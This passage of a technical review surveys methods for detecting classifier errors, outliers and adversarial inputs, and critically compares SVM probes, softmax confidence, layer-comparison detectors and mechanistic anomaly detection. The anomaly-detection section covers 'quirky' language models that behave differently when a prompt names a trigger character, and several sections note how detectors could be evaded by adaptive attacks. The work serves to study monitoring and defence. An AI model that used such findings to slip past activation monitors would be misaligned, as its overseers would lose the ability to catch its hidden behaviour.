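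Gorbett and Blanchard used equal numbers of errors and correct images. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part a probe trained on the other four. The errors were ordinary mistakes, outliers, corrupted images (with noise or blur, for example) and adversarial inputs from four standard attacks. They kept a corrupted or adversarial image only if the network misclassified it. The table compares the AUROC of the network's confidence with that of the SVM:

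| Errors | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: SVM | Tiny ImageNet: confidence | Tiny ImageNet: SVM | ImageNet: confidence | ImageNet: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| Photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them (ImageNet-A) | – | – | – | – | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| Outliers: scenes (SUN) | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.994 | 0.830 | 0.983 |
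| Outliers: scenes (Places365) | – | – | 0.882 | 0.992 | 0.846 | 0.983 |
| Outliers: other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.925 | 0.970 | – | – | – | – |
| Outliers: house numbers | 0.954 | 1.000 | – | – | – | – |
| Outliers: objects that networks classify confidently (ImageNet-O) | – | – | – | – | 0.656 | 0.897 |
| Corrupted images | 0.945 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.994 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial: FGSM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
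| Adversarial: Carlini–Wagner l₂ | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Adversarial: Carlini–Wagner l∞ | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Adversarial: PGD | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| All kinds pooled | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.881 | 0.941 |

Two of the paper's column headings for ImageNet conflict with its abstract and appear to be swapped. The values above follow the abstract. Under the headings as printed, the SVM's values would be 0.868 on ordinary mistakes and 0.947 on the pool.

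The SVM clearly beats confidence on outliers and corrupted images. On ordinary mistakes, the gain is 0.009 for CIFAR-10 and 0.045 for ImageNet, and the SVM does slightly worse than confidence on Tiny ImageNet. That loss is a bad sign because confidence was one of the SVM's inputs, so the SVM could have matched the baseline by ignoring the others.

The SVM could have scored highly on corrupted images by recognising corruption instead of mistakes, because all the correctly classified images were clean. Gorbett and Blanchard checked this on CIFAR-10 by separating misclassified corrupted images from correctly classified corrupted ones. The AUROC was 0.956, so most of the separation remained.

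### What the pooled result hides

Gorbett and Blanchard report pooled AUROCs of 0.941 for ImageNet, 0.957 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.973 for CIFAR-10 in their abstract. The last two figures come from networks that other researchers had trained with extra outlier images, so that the networks would give low-confidence answers on such images. On the standard networks, the SVM reached 0.931 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.969 for CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet, the SVM's pooled AUROC was higher on the outlier-trained networks, but its AUROC on ordinary mistakes was lower, at 0.820 compared with 0.847 on the standard networks.

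Pooling can hide such a decline. If the probe and the set of correct images are fixed, the pooled AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by the number of errors of that kind. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 475 test images, while most of the other sets held at least 3,500 images. If the pool included every image from each set, these ordinary mistakes made up at most a few per cent of it. A probe that did no better than chance on them would lose only about 0.01 in pooled AUROC.

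Gorbett and Blanchard also found that the errors the pooled probes missed were PGD images, on which the network's confidence averaged nearly 100%. A probe trained only on PGD images detected them almost perfectly, but its user would need to know that such an attack was coming.

The 475 mistakes are also few for a probe of this size. Each training run had about 380 mistakes and 380 correct images, with 2,058 numbers per image. A linear probe can usually fit any labels when it has so many more numbers per image than images. The gain of 0.009 over confidence is about as large as the sampling error of either AUROC.

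Balancing the data changes the precision, the share of flagged images that are mistakes, but not the AUROC, which compares one mistake with one correct image at a time. On ImageNet, a detector threshold that caught 95% of ordinary mistakes also flagged 39.5% of the correct images, compared with 50.6% when thresholding confidence instead. With equal numbers of mistakes and correct images, 71% of the images the detector flagged would be mistakes, but for a network with a 5% error rate, only 11% would be.

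Gorbett and Blanchard also tested whether a probe works on a kind of error missing from its training data. On CIFAR-10, a probe trained on outliers, corrupted images and FGSM attacks detected ordinary mistakes with an AUROC of 0.863. Confidence scored 0.930 and needs no labelled errors. For detecting ordinary mistakes, a large training set of other errors is therefore a poor substitute for a smaller set of ordinary mistakes.

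The paper's most encouraging result is on CIFAR-10 errors with a confidence above 0.99999. Confidence detected these barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.513, while the SVM reached 0.922. However, ordinary mistakes were probably a small part of this test, which also included outliers, corrupted images and adversarial inputs. The paper gives 342 errors of each type except PGD, but that count doesn't fit its other results. If 342 of the 475 ordinary mistakes had been this confident and confidence had ranked them at chance, confidence's AUROC over all 475 could not have exceeded about 0.65, yet the paper reports 0.930.

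None of the four attacks was designed to fool the SVM. Gorbett and Blanchard warn that an attack on the penultimate features would probably defeat it, and cite LOTS, an attack that alters an image until its activations resemble those of another image. Adding more labelled examples of the same four attacks to the training data would not remove this weakness.

### Confidence as the baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the comparison that researchers still use: flag the predictions whose largest softmax probability is lowest. They tested it on images and text, including these tasks:

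| Task | Error rate | Average confidence on mistakes | AUROC on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| Movie reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |

When a classifier's confidence averages 80% on its wrong answers, that confidence is a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Confidence can still rank predictions well, because it is usually higher on correct answers.

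Their CIFAR-10 test also shows how much balancing the data affects the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates. With confidence as the detection score, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an area of 0.43 on the natural test set, where 5% of the images were misclassified. Gorbett and Blanchard measured 0.905 on balanced data, although the AUROC was 0.93 in both studies.

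Confidence suits ordinary mistakes because it depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. For any two classes i and j, the softmax probabilities satisfy

ln(p_i/p_j) = (w_i − w_j) · h + b_i − b_j,

which is zero on the boundary between them and grows in proportion to the distance from it. A centroid distance measures how unusual the activations are for the predicted class, which is a different question. A dog in an odd pose can have unusual activations and still be far from every boundary, and the network will probably classify it correctly.

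Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector from a network's internal representations. It detected outliers, such as speech with background noise, much better than the network's confidence did, but they didn't test it on ordinary mistakes.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They measured the error rate among the predictions a detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. The table gives this rate as errors per 1,000 accepted predictions, on test images from the same distribution as the training data. The first three columns of results are for convolutional networks and the last two are for a vision transformer. The learned error head is ConfidNet, an extension of the classifier trained to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to the true class.

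| Test images | Confidence | Learned error head | Confidence averaged over 50 runs | Transformer: confidence | Transformer: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 143 | 52.6 | 86.1 | 188 |
| ImageNet objects in broad groups | 8.19 | 8.30 | 7.79 | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| Tissue scans | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.23 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
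| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.75 | 4.02 | 5.21 |

Mahalanobis distance does worse than confidence on all six sets. The learned head beats plain confidence on three sets, but beats averaged confidence only on tissue scans. Averaged confidence comes from running the network 50 times with random parts switched off, which takes more computation and also makes the classifier more accurate. This measure improves with both better detection and fewer mistakes, so averaging raises it in both ways.

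Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make confidence look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest probability rounds to exactly 1 once the network's largest output exceeds the others by about 17, so all such predictions tie. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, confidence had an AUROC of 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. An activation-based method could appear to beat confidence by several points just because of this rounding. The rounding may also have contributed to the near-chance result for confidence in Gorbett and Blanchard's test above 0.99999.

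### Newer comparisons on ordinary mistakes

Confidence is computed from the last layer's activations, so the best possible detector using those activations would detect mistakes at least as well as confidence does. When a detector using those activations performs worse than confidence, the cause is either the method or the training data.

In a small example, adding centroid distance to Gogulapati's combination of confidence and entropy lowered its AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.881. The combination was a logistic regression trained on the 1,000 fitting images. Overfitting is an unlikely cause with only three inputs. Gogulapati suggests that most confidence values are packed so closely near 1 that noise in the distance reorders them, but did not test this. If that is right, an engineer might do better by giving the regression the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads those values out.

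In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested what activations could add to confidence on ImageNet. Used alone, distance scores that compared an image with its predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than scores that compared it with all classes together. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the scores with confidence, because confidence already contained most of the information about mistakes that the distance to a class cluster provided.

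Unusual values in directions that do little to separate the classes still improved detection slightly. Shin and Kim's detector combines confidence with nearest-neighbour distance in these directions, measured within the predicted class. They chose the weights using labelled mistakes on ordinary validation images, giving confidence 95% of the weight on the networks where it already worked well and 70% on the network where it worked worst. On corrupted and otherwise shifted images, the combination raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 on one network and from 0.832 to 0.841 on another. Their main results are for such shifted images, so they are only indirect evidence about mistakes on ordinary images.

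Other recent results are mixed. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) introduces MACS, a score that draws on several layers. In its tests on ordinary mistakes by two image classifiers, MACS had the lowest false-positive rate, but a competing score, DOC, had the highest AUROC. *RAT* (2025) reports improvements over confidence on many benchmarks, using an estimate of the smallest change to an image that would flip its predicted label. That score tests the class boundary by altering the input, so its success is little evidence about methods that read activations.

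*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) claims the largest gain from using activations, but its result is weak evidence that they help. It reports an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.50 to 0.55 for existing methods. The average covers three training runs and has a standard deviation of 0.253, about what two runs at 0.93 and one at chance would produce. Hendrycks and Gimpel found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.97 when they used confidence to detect ordinary mistakes, far above the baselines in the 2026 paper, so that paper probably used a different kind of test.

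*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely detect mistakes better than simple output-based ones. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, with output confidence beating activation probes on six of the seven models above 410 million parameters. Confidence computed in 64-bit arithmetic is therefore the sensible starting point for ordinary mistakes. An activation probe is worth adding only if it improves results on held-out mistakes, as it seems to have done for Gorbett and Blanchard on ImageNet.

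### Boundary mistakes, confident mistakes and wrong labels

Most ordinary mistakes in Gogulapati's experiment had relatively low confidence. The least confident tenth of the test images contained 425 of the 708 mistakes, and the less confident half contained 700. One would expect mistakes like these near a class boundary. A confidence threshold already catches many of them, so a probe can add little.

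Some mistakes lay close to a centroid, where a detector that uses only distance is likely to miss them. The half of the images nearest their centroids contained 48 mistakes. At least 40 of these had below-median confidence, because the more confident half of the images contained only 8 mistakes. A detector that also used confidence could have caught some of these mistakes.

The 8 confident mistakes are harder to detect and would give a probe almost no training data. At 8 per 10,000 images, collecting 500 of them would take 625,000 labelled images. An engineer could train the probe on confident outliers or adversarial inputs instead, but those may differ from ordinary mistakes in the very directions the probe would use. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their own detector misses a confident error whose activations are typical of the wrong class. A probe could still separate such errors from correct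 inputs if the errors shared a direction, but nobody in these comparisons has shown that ordinary confident mistakes share one.

Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. If the test set labels a photograph of a cat as "dog" and the network confidently answers "cat", the prediction is counted as a mistake. A detector that correctly leaves it unflagged is scored as missing a mistake. These cases look exactly like mistakes deep inside a cluster, because the image belongs in that cluster. A handful of wrong labels among the 708 mistakes would hardly change the AUROC, but they could account for most or all of the 8 confident mistakes.

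Wrong labels can also damage the probe. If 5 of the 76 mistakes in Gogulapati's fitting set were really correct predictions with wrong labels, about 7% of the error examples would train the probe to flag normal activations. Checking the most confident mistakes by hand takes little time because there are so few, and it should come before training a detector on them.

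## Comparing layers and tracing the computation

Suppose a network misclassifies an image of a dog as a cat, and the image's last-layer activations lie in the middle of the cat cluster. A detector that uses only the last layer may be unable to tell this image from one of a real cat. But in most of the earlier layers, the image's activations may have differed from those of cat images. Several methods therefore compare activations across layers and flag inputs whose early activations don't fit their late ones.

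### Why two layers can reveal more together

Take one number from an early layer, e, and one from a late layer, l. Suppose that over correctly classified cats both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is ρ. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the pair is

D² = (e² − 2ρel + l²)/(1 − ρ²),

and 5% of the correctly classified cats have a D² above 5.99. Three misclassified dogs might then score as follows:

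| e | l | ρ | D² | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.95 | 40 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.9 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.0 | No |

In the top row, each number is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is very unusual because a cat with a low e almost always has a low l when ρ is 0.95. A detector that adds up separate distances for each layer would miss this dog, since both distances are small.

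The middle row has the same dog, but the early number is now a poor predictor of the late one, so the combination is no longer suspicious. The dog in the bottom row resembles a typical cat at both layers, so comparing the layers doesn't help.

### Following class labels through the network

Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, built a detector on this idea. An attacker usually makes only a small change to an image, so they expected the early layers to place the altered image near its original class and the late layers to place it near the attacker's target class. Normal images should settle on a class sooner. The detector works like this:

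1. Take images that the classifier didn't see in training, run them through the network, and reduce each layer's activations to their 100 main directions of variation.
2. At every layer, label each image by a vote among its five nearest neighbours. Each image now has a sequence of labels, one per layer.
3. For each step i from one layer to the next, measure the share p_i of normal images whose label changes there.
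4. Score a new image by the log-likelihood of its pattern of changes, Σ_i [s_i ln p_i + (1 − s_i) ln(1 − p_i)], where s_i is 1 if the label changes at step i and 0 if it doesn't. A low value is suspicious.

Suppose 40%, 20%, 5% and 1% of normal images change label at a network's four steps, respectively. An image that changes label only at the first step scores −1.2, while one that changes only at the last step scores −5.4. The score doesn't depend on which classes are involved, so a late change from dog to cat counts the same as a late change from truck to frog. It is also calculated as if changes at different steps were independent, which is probably not quite true.

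Katzir and Elovici tested the detector on Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for a small alteration that produces a chosen wrong label. The AUROC was 0.91 for handwritten digits on a six-layer network and 0.92 for CIFAR-10 on VGG16, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to raise the target class's pre-softmax score at least 5 above every other class's, giving it a probability of at least 94%. Because these were high-confidence errors, the result is encouraging for detecting in-cluster errors.

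Katzir and Elovici found that normal images the CIFAR-10 network misclassified also tended to change label often from layer to layer, especially in the last ten layers. The network misclassified 6.3% of normal images overall, but 30–40% of those the detector wrongly flagged as adversarial. The detector was therefore about six to ten times as likely to flag a misclassified normal image as a correctly classified one.

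Leaving misclassified images out of the normal set raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.95. If the adversarial images were the same in both calculations, this rise implies an AUROC of roughly 0.5 between misclassified normal images and adversarial images, since 0.937 × 0.95 + 0.063 × 0.47 ≈ 0.92. A misclassified normal image was therefore about as likely as an adversarial one to be scored as the more suspicious of the two.

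That doesn't make the detector better than confidence at catching ordinary mistakes. Katzir and Elovici didn't compare the two, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence baseline already had an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 mistakes. The two scores may catch many of the same mistakes, because an ambiguous image near a class boundary will probably both change label late and receive low confidence.

Katzir and Elovici did not test their detector against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector and tries to evade it. They expected the nearest-neighbour vote to block simple adaptive attacks because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but they noted that hiding the gradient is not enough to make a defence secure.

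### Comparing each layer with class centroids

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Neural Activations*, Annett, Andersen and colleagues (2021) used class centroids instead of neighbours. They fine-tuned two existing networks, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, on part of ImageNet. At each layer, they reduced each image's activations to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. They then averaged these numbers over the correctly classified images in each class to get its centroid.

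The score is a weighted share of the layers that agree with the network's prediction,

S = Σ_i w_i a_i / Σ_i w_i,

where a_i is 1 if the nearest centroid at layer i belongs to the predicted class and 0 otherwise. The weights w_i depend on the layer, because disagreement near the end of the network seemed to be a stronger sign of an attack. A low S is suspicious.

The centroid score's AUROC was 0.74 for Carlini–Wagner inputs and 0.66 for inputs from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. Annett and colleagues used the network's output probabilities as a baseline and reported AUROCs of 0.0067 and 0.085. Comparing the two methods by these figures is misleading, even though the centroid score's AUROCs are much higher.

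Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The baseline's AUROC of 0.0067 means that it ranked almost every pair of adversarial and normal images in the wrong order, so it still separated the two groups almost perfectly. Reversing its sign would give 0.993 for Carlini–Wagner inputs and 0.915 for FGSM inputs, both well above the centroid score. Annett and colleagues attribute the low values to using output probabilities for a task they were not trained for, but that would explain a value near 0.5, not near 0.

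The most likely explanation is that the calculation flagged high confidence instead of low confidence. Carlini–Wagner attacks often stop soon after the label changes, which leaves the network with low confidence, so the usual rule of flagging low confidence would have worked very well. The adversarial images may instead have had higher confidence than nearly all normal ones, in which case a defender would have needed to know to flag high confidence. In either case, the published baseline is not a fair test of the centroid score.

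Reducing each layer to two numbers probably lowered accuracy a lot, and Annett and colleagues expected more dimensions to help. They ran no adaptive test. They also meant the score to catch ordinary mistakes, but reported no separate AUROC for them.

### Predicting late activations from early ones

Another way to compare layers is to predict one from the other. In the two-number example with ρ = 0.95, the best prediction of l is 0.95e, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.31. For the dog with e = −1 and l = 1, the prediction is −0.95, which is wrong by more than six standard deviations.

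Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, applied this idea to full networks and called the method Layer Regression. They join parts of the activations from three earlier layers into one vector, v. A small neural network m then learns to predict the activations h of the last layer before the output, using only clean images. The detector score is the squared prediction error,

s(x) = |m(v) − h|².

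If an attacker slightly alters an image of a dog, its early activations barely change, so m still predicts dog-like final activations. The actual final activations are cat-like, so m's prediction error is large. This can happen even when those activations lie in the centre of the cat cluster.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the detector on six image classifiers, three convolutional networks and three transformers, against seven attacks. Its AUROC averaged 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100. The lowest single result was 0.846, for one transformer on CIFAR-100. The best of the seven other defences averaged 0.893 on ImageNet and 0.765 on CIFAR-100. The detector took only 0.4 milliseconds per image.

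However, the result depends heavily on the choice of earlier layers. For a transformer called DeiT on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs against two attacks were:

| Attention layers used for the prediction | PGD attack | PIF attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The first layer hardly changes under attack, but it predicts the final activations poorly. The last attention layer predicts them well, but the attack has already changed it, so its prediction still matches the final activations. Layers in between work best. Mumcu and Yilmaz used the 5th to 7th layers for their main DeiT results on CIFAR-100 and the 8th, 13th and 17th for those on ImageNet. They compared the layer sets on attacks that also appear in the main results, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic. Someone who chose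 the layers without examples of the attack might do noticeably worse.

They also give a proof that an attack changes the final layer more than the first, but this can't be true of every network. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, we could multiply the first layer's activations by 1,000 and divide the next layer's incoming weights by 1,000. The output would stay the same, but the attack would change the first layer 1,000 times as much. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

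All seven attacks targeted only the classifier. Mumcu and Yilmaz leave attacks that fool both the classifier and the detector to future work. They suggest that varying the choice of layers would make such attacks harder, but they didn't test this.

Their tests also did not cover ordinary mistakes. All the clean images were correctly classified, and all the errors were adversarial. The method may well be less successful on ordinary mistakes, because the regression learns to imitate what the network usually does with a given set of early activations. If a dog has a cat's colouring and pose, the network's early activations may already resemble those for a cat. The regression will then predict cat-like final activations, and the network will produce them, so the prediction error will be small even though both are wrong.

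### Representing the computation as a graph

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records the whole computation as a graph. Each node represents one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer, and stores the mean of its activations, their overall size and a measure of how many are near zero. The graph also marks which nodes have activations above a threshold. Edges join nodes in connected layers and carry the weights between them. A second neural network, designed to process graphs, learns from labelled examples to tell normal inputs from adversarial ones.

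The network's weights are the same for every input, so all the information about any one input comes from the activations. The graph adds a record of how the activations connect, which might make unusual routes through the network easier to learn. Ben Hmida and colleagues didn't test whether the edges improve detection, so a simpler classifier given the same statistics from every layer might do as well.

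They tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 against six attacks. When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, using 1,600 graphs for training and 400 for testing, the AUROC ranged from 0.9945 to 0.9998. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught between 89% and 99% of the adversarial images. On two malware classifiers, each tested with one attack, it separated adversarial from clean inputs perfectly.

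Another test used attacks missing from the training data. Of the six image attacks, three used the network's internal gradients and three did not. A detector trained on either group recognised the other with an AUROC of at least 0.997. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 30 adversarial and 30 normal images per attack. Even if a detector catches all 30 adversarial images, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, and 30 normal images are too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

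The attacks were also unusually strong. They could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the default that Mumcu and Yilmaz used for PGD. Changes of that size are easy to see. Ben Hmida and colleagues don't report testing the detector on correctly classified images with equally strong random noise added. Such a test would show whether the detector responds to errors or just to heavy alterations.

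The method is also slow. Ben Hmida and colleagues estimate that extracting a graph from the image classifier takes 15–25 milliseconds, but they measured 16–21 seconds and conclude that the method currently suits offline analysis. They did not run an adaptive test, which they call a crucial next step.

### Are hidden activations enough?

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, questions whether activations are the right description of what a network does with an input. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different activations. For example, take a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output:

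hidden = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ + 1), output = 2 × hidden.

For the input (1, 1), the hidden activation is 3 and the output is 6. If we multiply everything entering the hidden neuron by 10 and change the output weight from 2 to 0.2, the hidden activation becomes 30 but the output is still 6. The two networks also agree on every other input.

Armenta instead studies the knowledge matrix, which has one row per class and records how much each input value contributed to that class's output. For ReLU networks, each row has one entry per input value, equal to that value times the output's gradient with respect to it, and one additional entry for the combined effect of the offsets. In the example, the row is (6, −2, 2), which sums to the output of 6, and the rescaling does not change it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the matrix has 10 rows and 3,073 columns.

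This argument is sound for comparing different networks, but it matters less for a detector, which works with one fixed network. Rescaling the neurons also leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged if the engineer refits the detector, because the covariance matrix changes along with the activations. Euclidean distance and nearest-neighbour scores do depend on the scale.

In Armenta's own comparison, activations were clearly better for detection. It used AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 16 standard attacks and six kinds of detector, fitted only to clean images. Taking the best detector for each attack, the average AUROC was:

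| Input to the detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Knowledge matrix | 0.798 |
| Activations of the last layer before the output | 0.918 |
| Mahalanobis scores from several layers | 0.937 |

Activations did better than the knowledge matrix on all 16 attacks. With a Mahalanobis detector, the knowledge matrix's AUROC fell from 0.817 when 16 of its main directions were kept to 0.590 when 512 were kept. Armenta therefore drops Leblanc and colleagues' 2024 claim that the knowledge matrix is a good basis for detecting adversarial inputs. The comparison included no adaptive test. The multi-layer score beat the best single-layer results by 0.019, which suggests that using several layers helps a little.

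### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, applies the idea of an unusual route more broadly. An engineer records a model's internal activity on inputs where its behaviour can be trusted, then flags later inputs on which the model seems to reach its output in a different way. The engineer doesn't need to understand the normal mechanism or know what might trigger another one.

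To test this, researchers need a model that is known to use two different methods. EleutherAI, an AI research group, created "quirky" language models for this purpose in 2023 by fine-tuning a model on questions that named a character. The model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer too.

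The detector was fitted only to easy questions with Alice's name, then tested on separating Alice's hard questions from Bob's. A probe at each layer was trained to predict the model's answer, and the detector flagged unusual patterns in the probes' outputs. Its average AUROC was 0.95, rising to almost 0.99 on the tasks where the model had learned two clearly different behaviours.

In this version, a detector could succeed just by checking whether the prompt contained the name "Alice". EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with two groups of names, and used different Alice-like names for fitting and testing. On Mistral 7B, the best average AUROC fell to 0.87, or 0.94 for detectors that could also study the whole batch of unlabelled test questions before scoring them. These detectors can look for a second group in the batch, but they can't catch the first unusual input as it arrives.

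*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended the experiments to Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The best average AUROC on this model was 0.76 for detectors that didn't use the test batch and 0.79 for those that did. Results varied widely between tasks. The table below covers four tasks on which both models had learned the two behaviours. The "best" columns give the highest result from any combination of detector and layer, so they are optimistic estimates.

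| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was close to chance for Llama on city populations, even though Llama had learned two ways to answer the population questions. Results on arithmetic therefore don't reliably predict results on other tasks.

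Johnston and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a neighbour-based score across tasks and layers, and found that changing the detector made less difference than changing the task. The two sets of AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97. They also tried attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer would change if one of its components produced its average output instead. This comes closer to measuring the mechanism than activations do. It sometimes found a weak signal where activations gave none, but it did no better on average, and combining it with activations didn't help.

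What mattered was how far apart the two behaviours were in activation space. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

|μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each behaviour, and tr(Σ) is the total variance over both groups together. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A ratio of 0.1 can already be a clear separation, because tr(Σ) adds up the variance in thousands of directions while the two groups may differ in only a few.

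These detectors also flagged Bob's method when it gave the right answer. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would agree and 0.790 on questions where they would not. This is good evidence that the detector responded to something other than the answer, though that may have been the model's representation of the character rather than its method of reasoning. An answer reached by an unusual method can also be correct, so a flag doesn't establish an error. If Bob's rule were right 80% of the time, four out of five of his flagged answers would be correct.

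EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images. The AUROC was about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but no better than chance on a classifier built to resist attacks, possibly because fooling a resistant classifier requires changing the features it uses for normal images, so the altered image is processed more like a normal image. Attribution patching did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier. EleutherAI didn't test attackers who try to evade the detectors.

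### When the route reveals an error

Comparing layers works best on a slightly altered image from an attacker who ignores the detector. The early layers still reflect the original image while the late layers reflect the target class, and the method can detect this conflict. Results from Katzir and Elovici and from Mumcu and Yilmaz support this. Neither study reports a separate detection rate for in-cluster errors, which have typical final activations, so it is unclear how much the method helps with them. An engineer could find out by computing the AUROC on only the errors closest to their predicted class's centroid.

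Whether comparing layers catches an ordinary mistake depends largely on when the image starts to look like the wrong class. The predicted class for a blurred dog may switch between dog and cat several times before the last layer. Comparing layers can catch this, although checking for low confidence often would too. If a dog resembles a cat from the earliest layers, the detector finds no conflict between layers.

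Reading every layer removes the theoretical limit that applies to the last one. But to recognise the cat-like dog from its early activations, a detector has to tell dogs from cats where the network failed to. A detector that could do this reliably would be a better classifier than the network, but these methods use nearest-neighbour votes and small regressions, which are much simpler than the networks they check.

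Errors are hardest to detect when they come from the same computation as right answers. Suppose a classifier recognises ships mostly by the water around them, a rule that usually works. When it sees a seaplane on a lake, it detects the water and answers "ship" by the same steps it uses for real ships, so the computation looks normal at every layer. Language models may make factual errors in a similar way, by recalling a wrong fact through the same process as a correct one. Comparing computations can't expose such errors unless the input also differs in some other way, such as the shape of the wings, and the detector has learned that this difference matters.

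## Testing the detector on outliers

A detector's result on outliers depends heavily on which outliers the tester chooses. Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 receives a page of printed text, a fox and a blurred dog. A detector may reliably flag the page but miss the fox, and it may flag the blurred dog even though the classifier labelled it correctly.

### Unseen classes and changed appearance

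An input can differ from the training data because its class is new (semantic shift) or because a known class looks different (covariate shift). Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) give examples from driving in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*. For a network trained on city traffic, a kangaroo is an unseen class, while a car in unfamiliar weather is a known class that looks different. A car with a large bullbar also belongs to a known class but is an unusual example of it.

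A tester should distinguish between these cases. The detector should flag the kangaroo because the network has no correct label for it. But the network may classify the car correctly despite the weather, in which case flagging it would be a false alarm.

Many outlier tests change both the class and the style of the images. House numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network belong to new classes, but they also differ from the training images in shape, colour and background. A detector that flags them may have responded only to the style, so its success is weak evidence that it would flag a new class, such as a fox, photographed in the same style as the training images.

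### Near and far outliers

*OpenOOD*, a widely used benchmark, sorts outliers into near and far sets. In its first version (2022), near outliers differ from the training data only in class, while far outliers also differ visibly in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to ImageNet. Its near outliers for CIFAR-10 are pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and its far outliers are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

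ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which new classes were close to them, so they called an outlier set "near" if detectors did badly on it. This definition partly explains why detectors do worse on near sets than on far sets for ImageNet. There is also a smaller gap for CIFAR-10, where they grouped the sets by content.

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ViM combines activations with the network's outputs, and ASH removes many of the activations before computing the output.

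| Score | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
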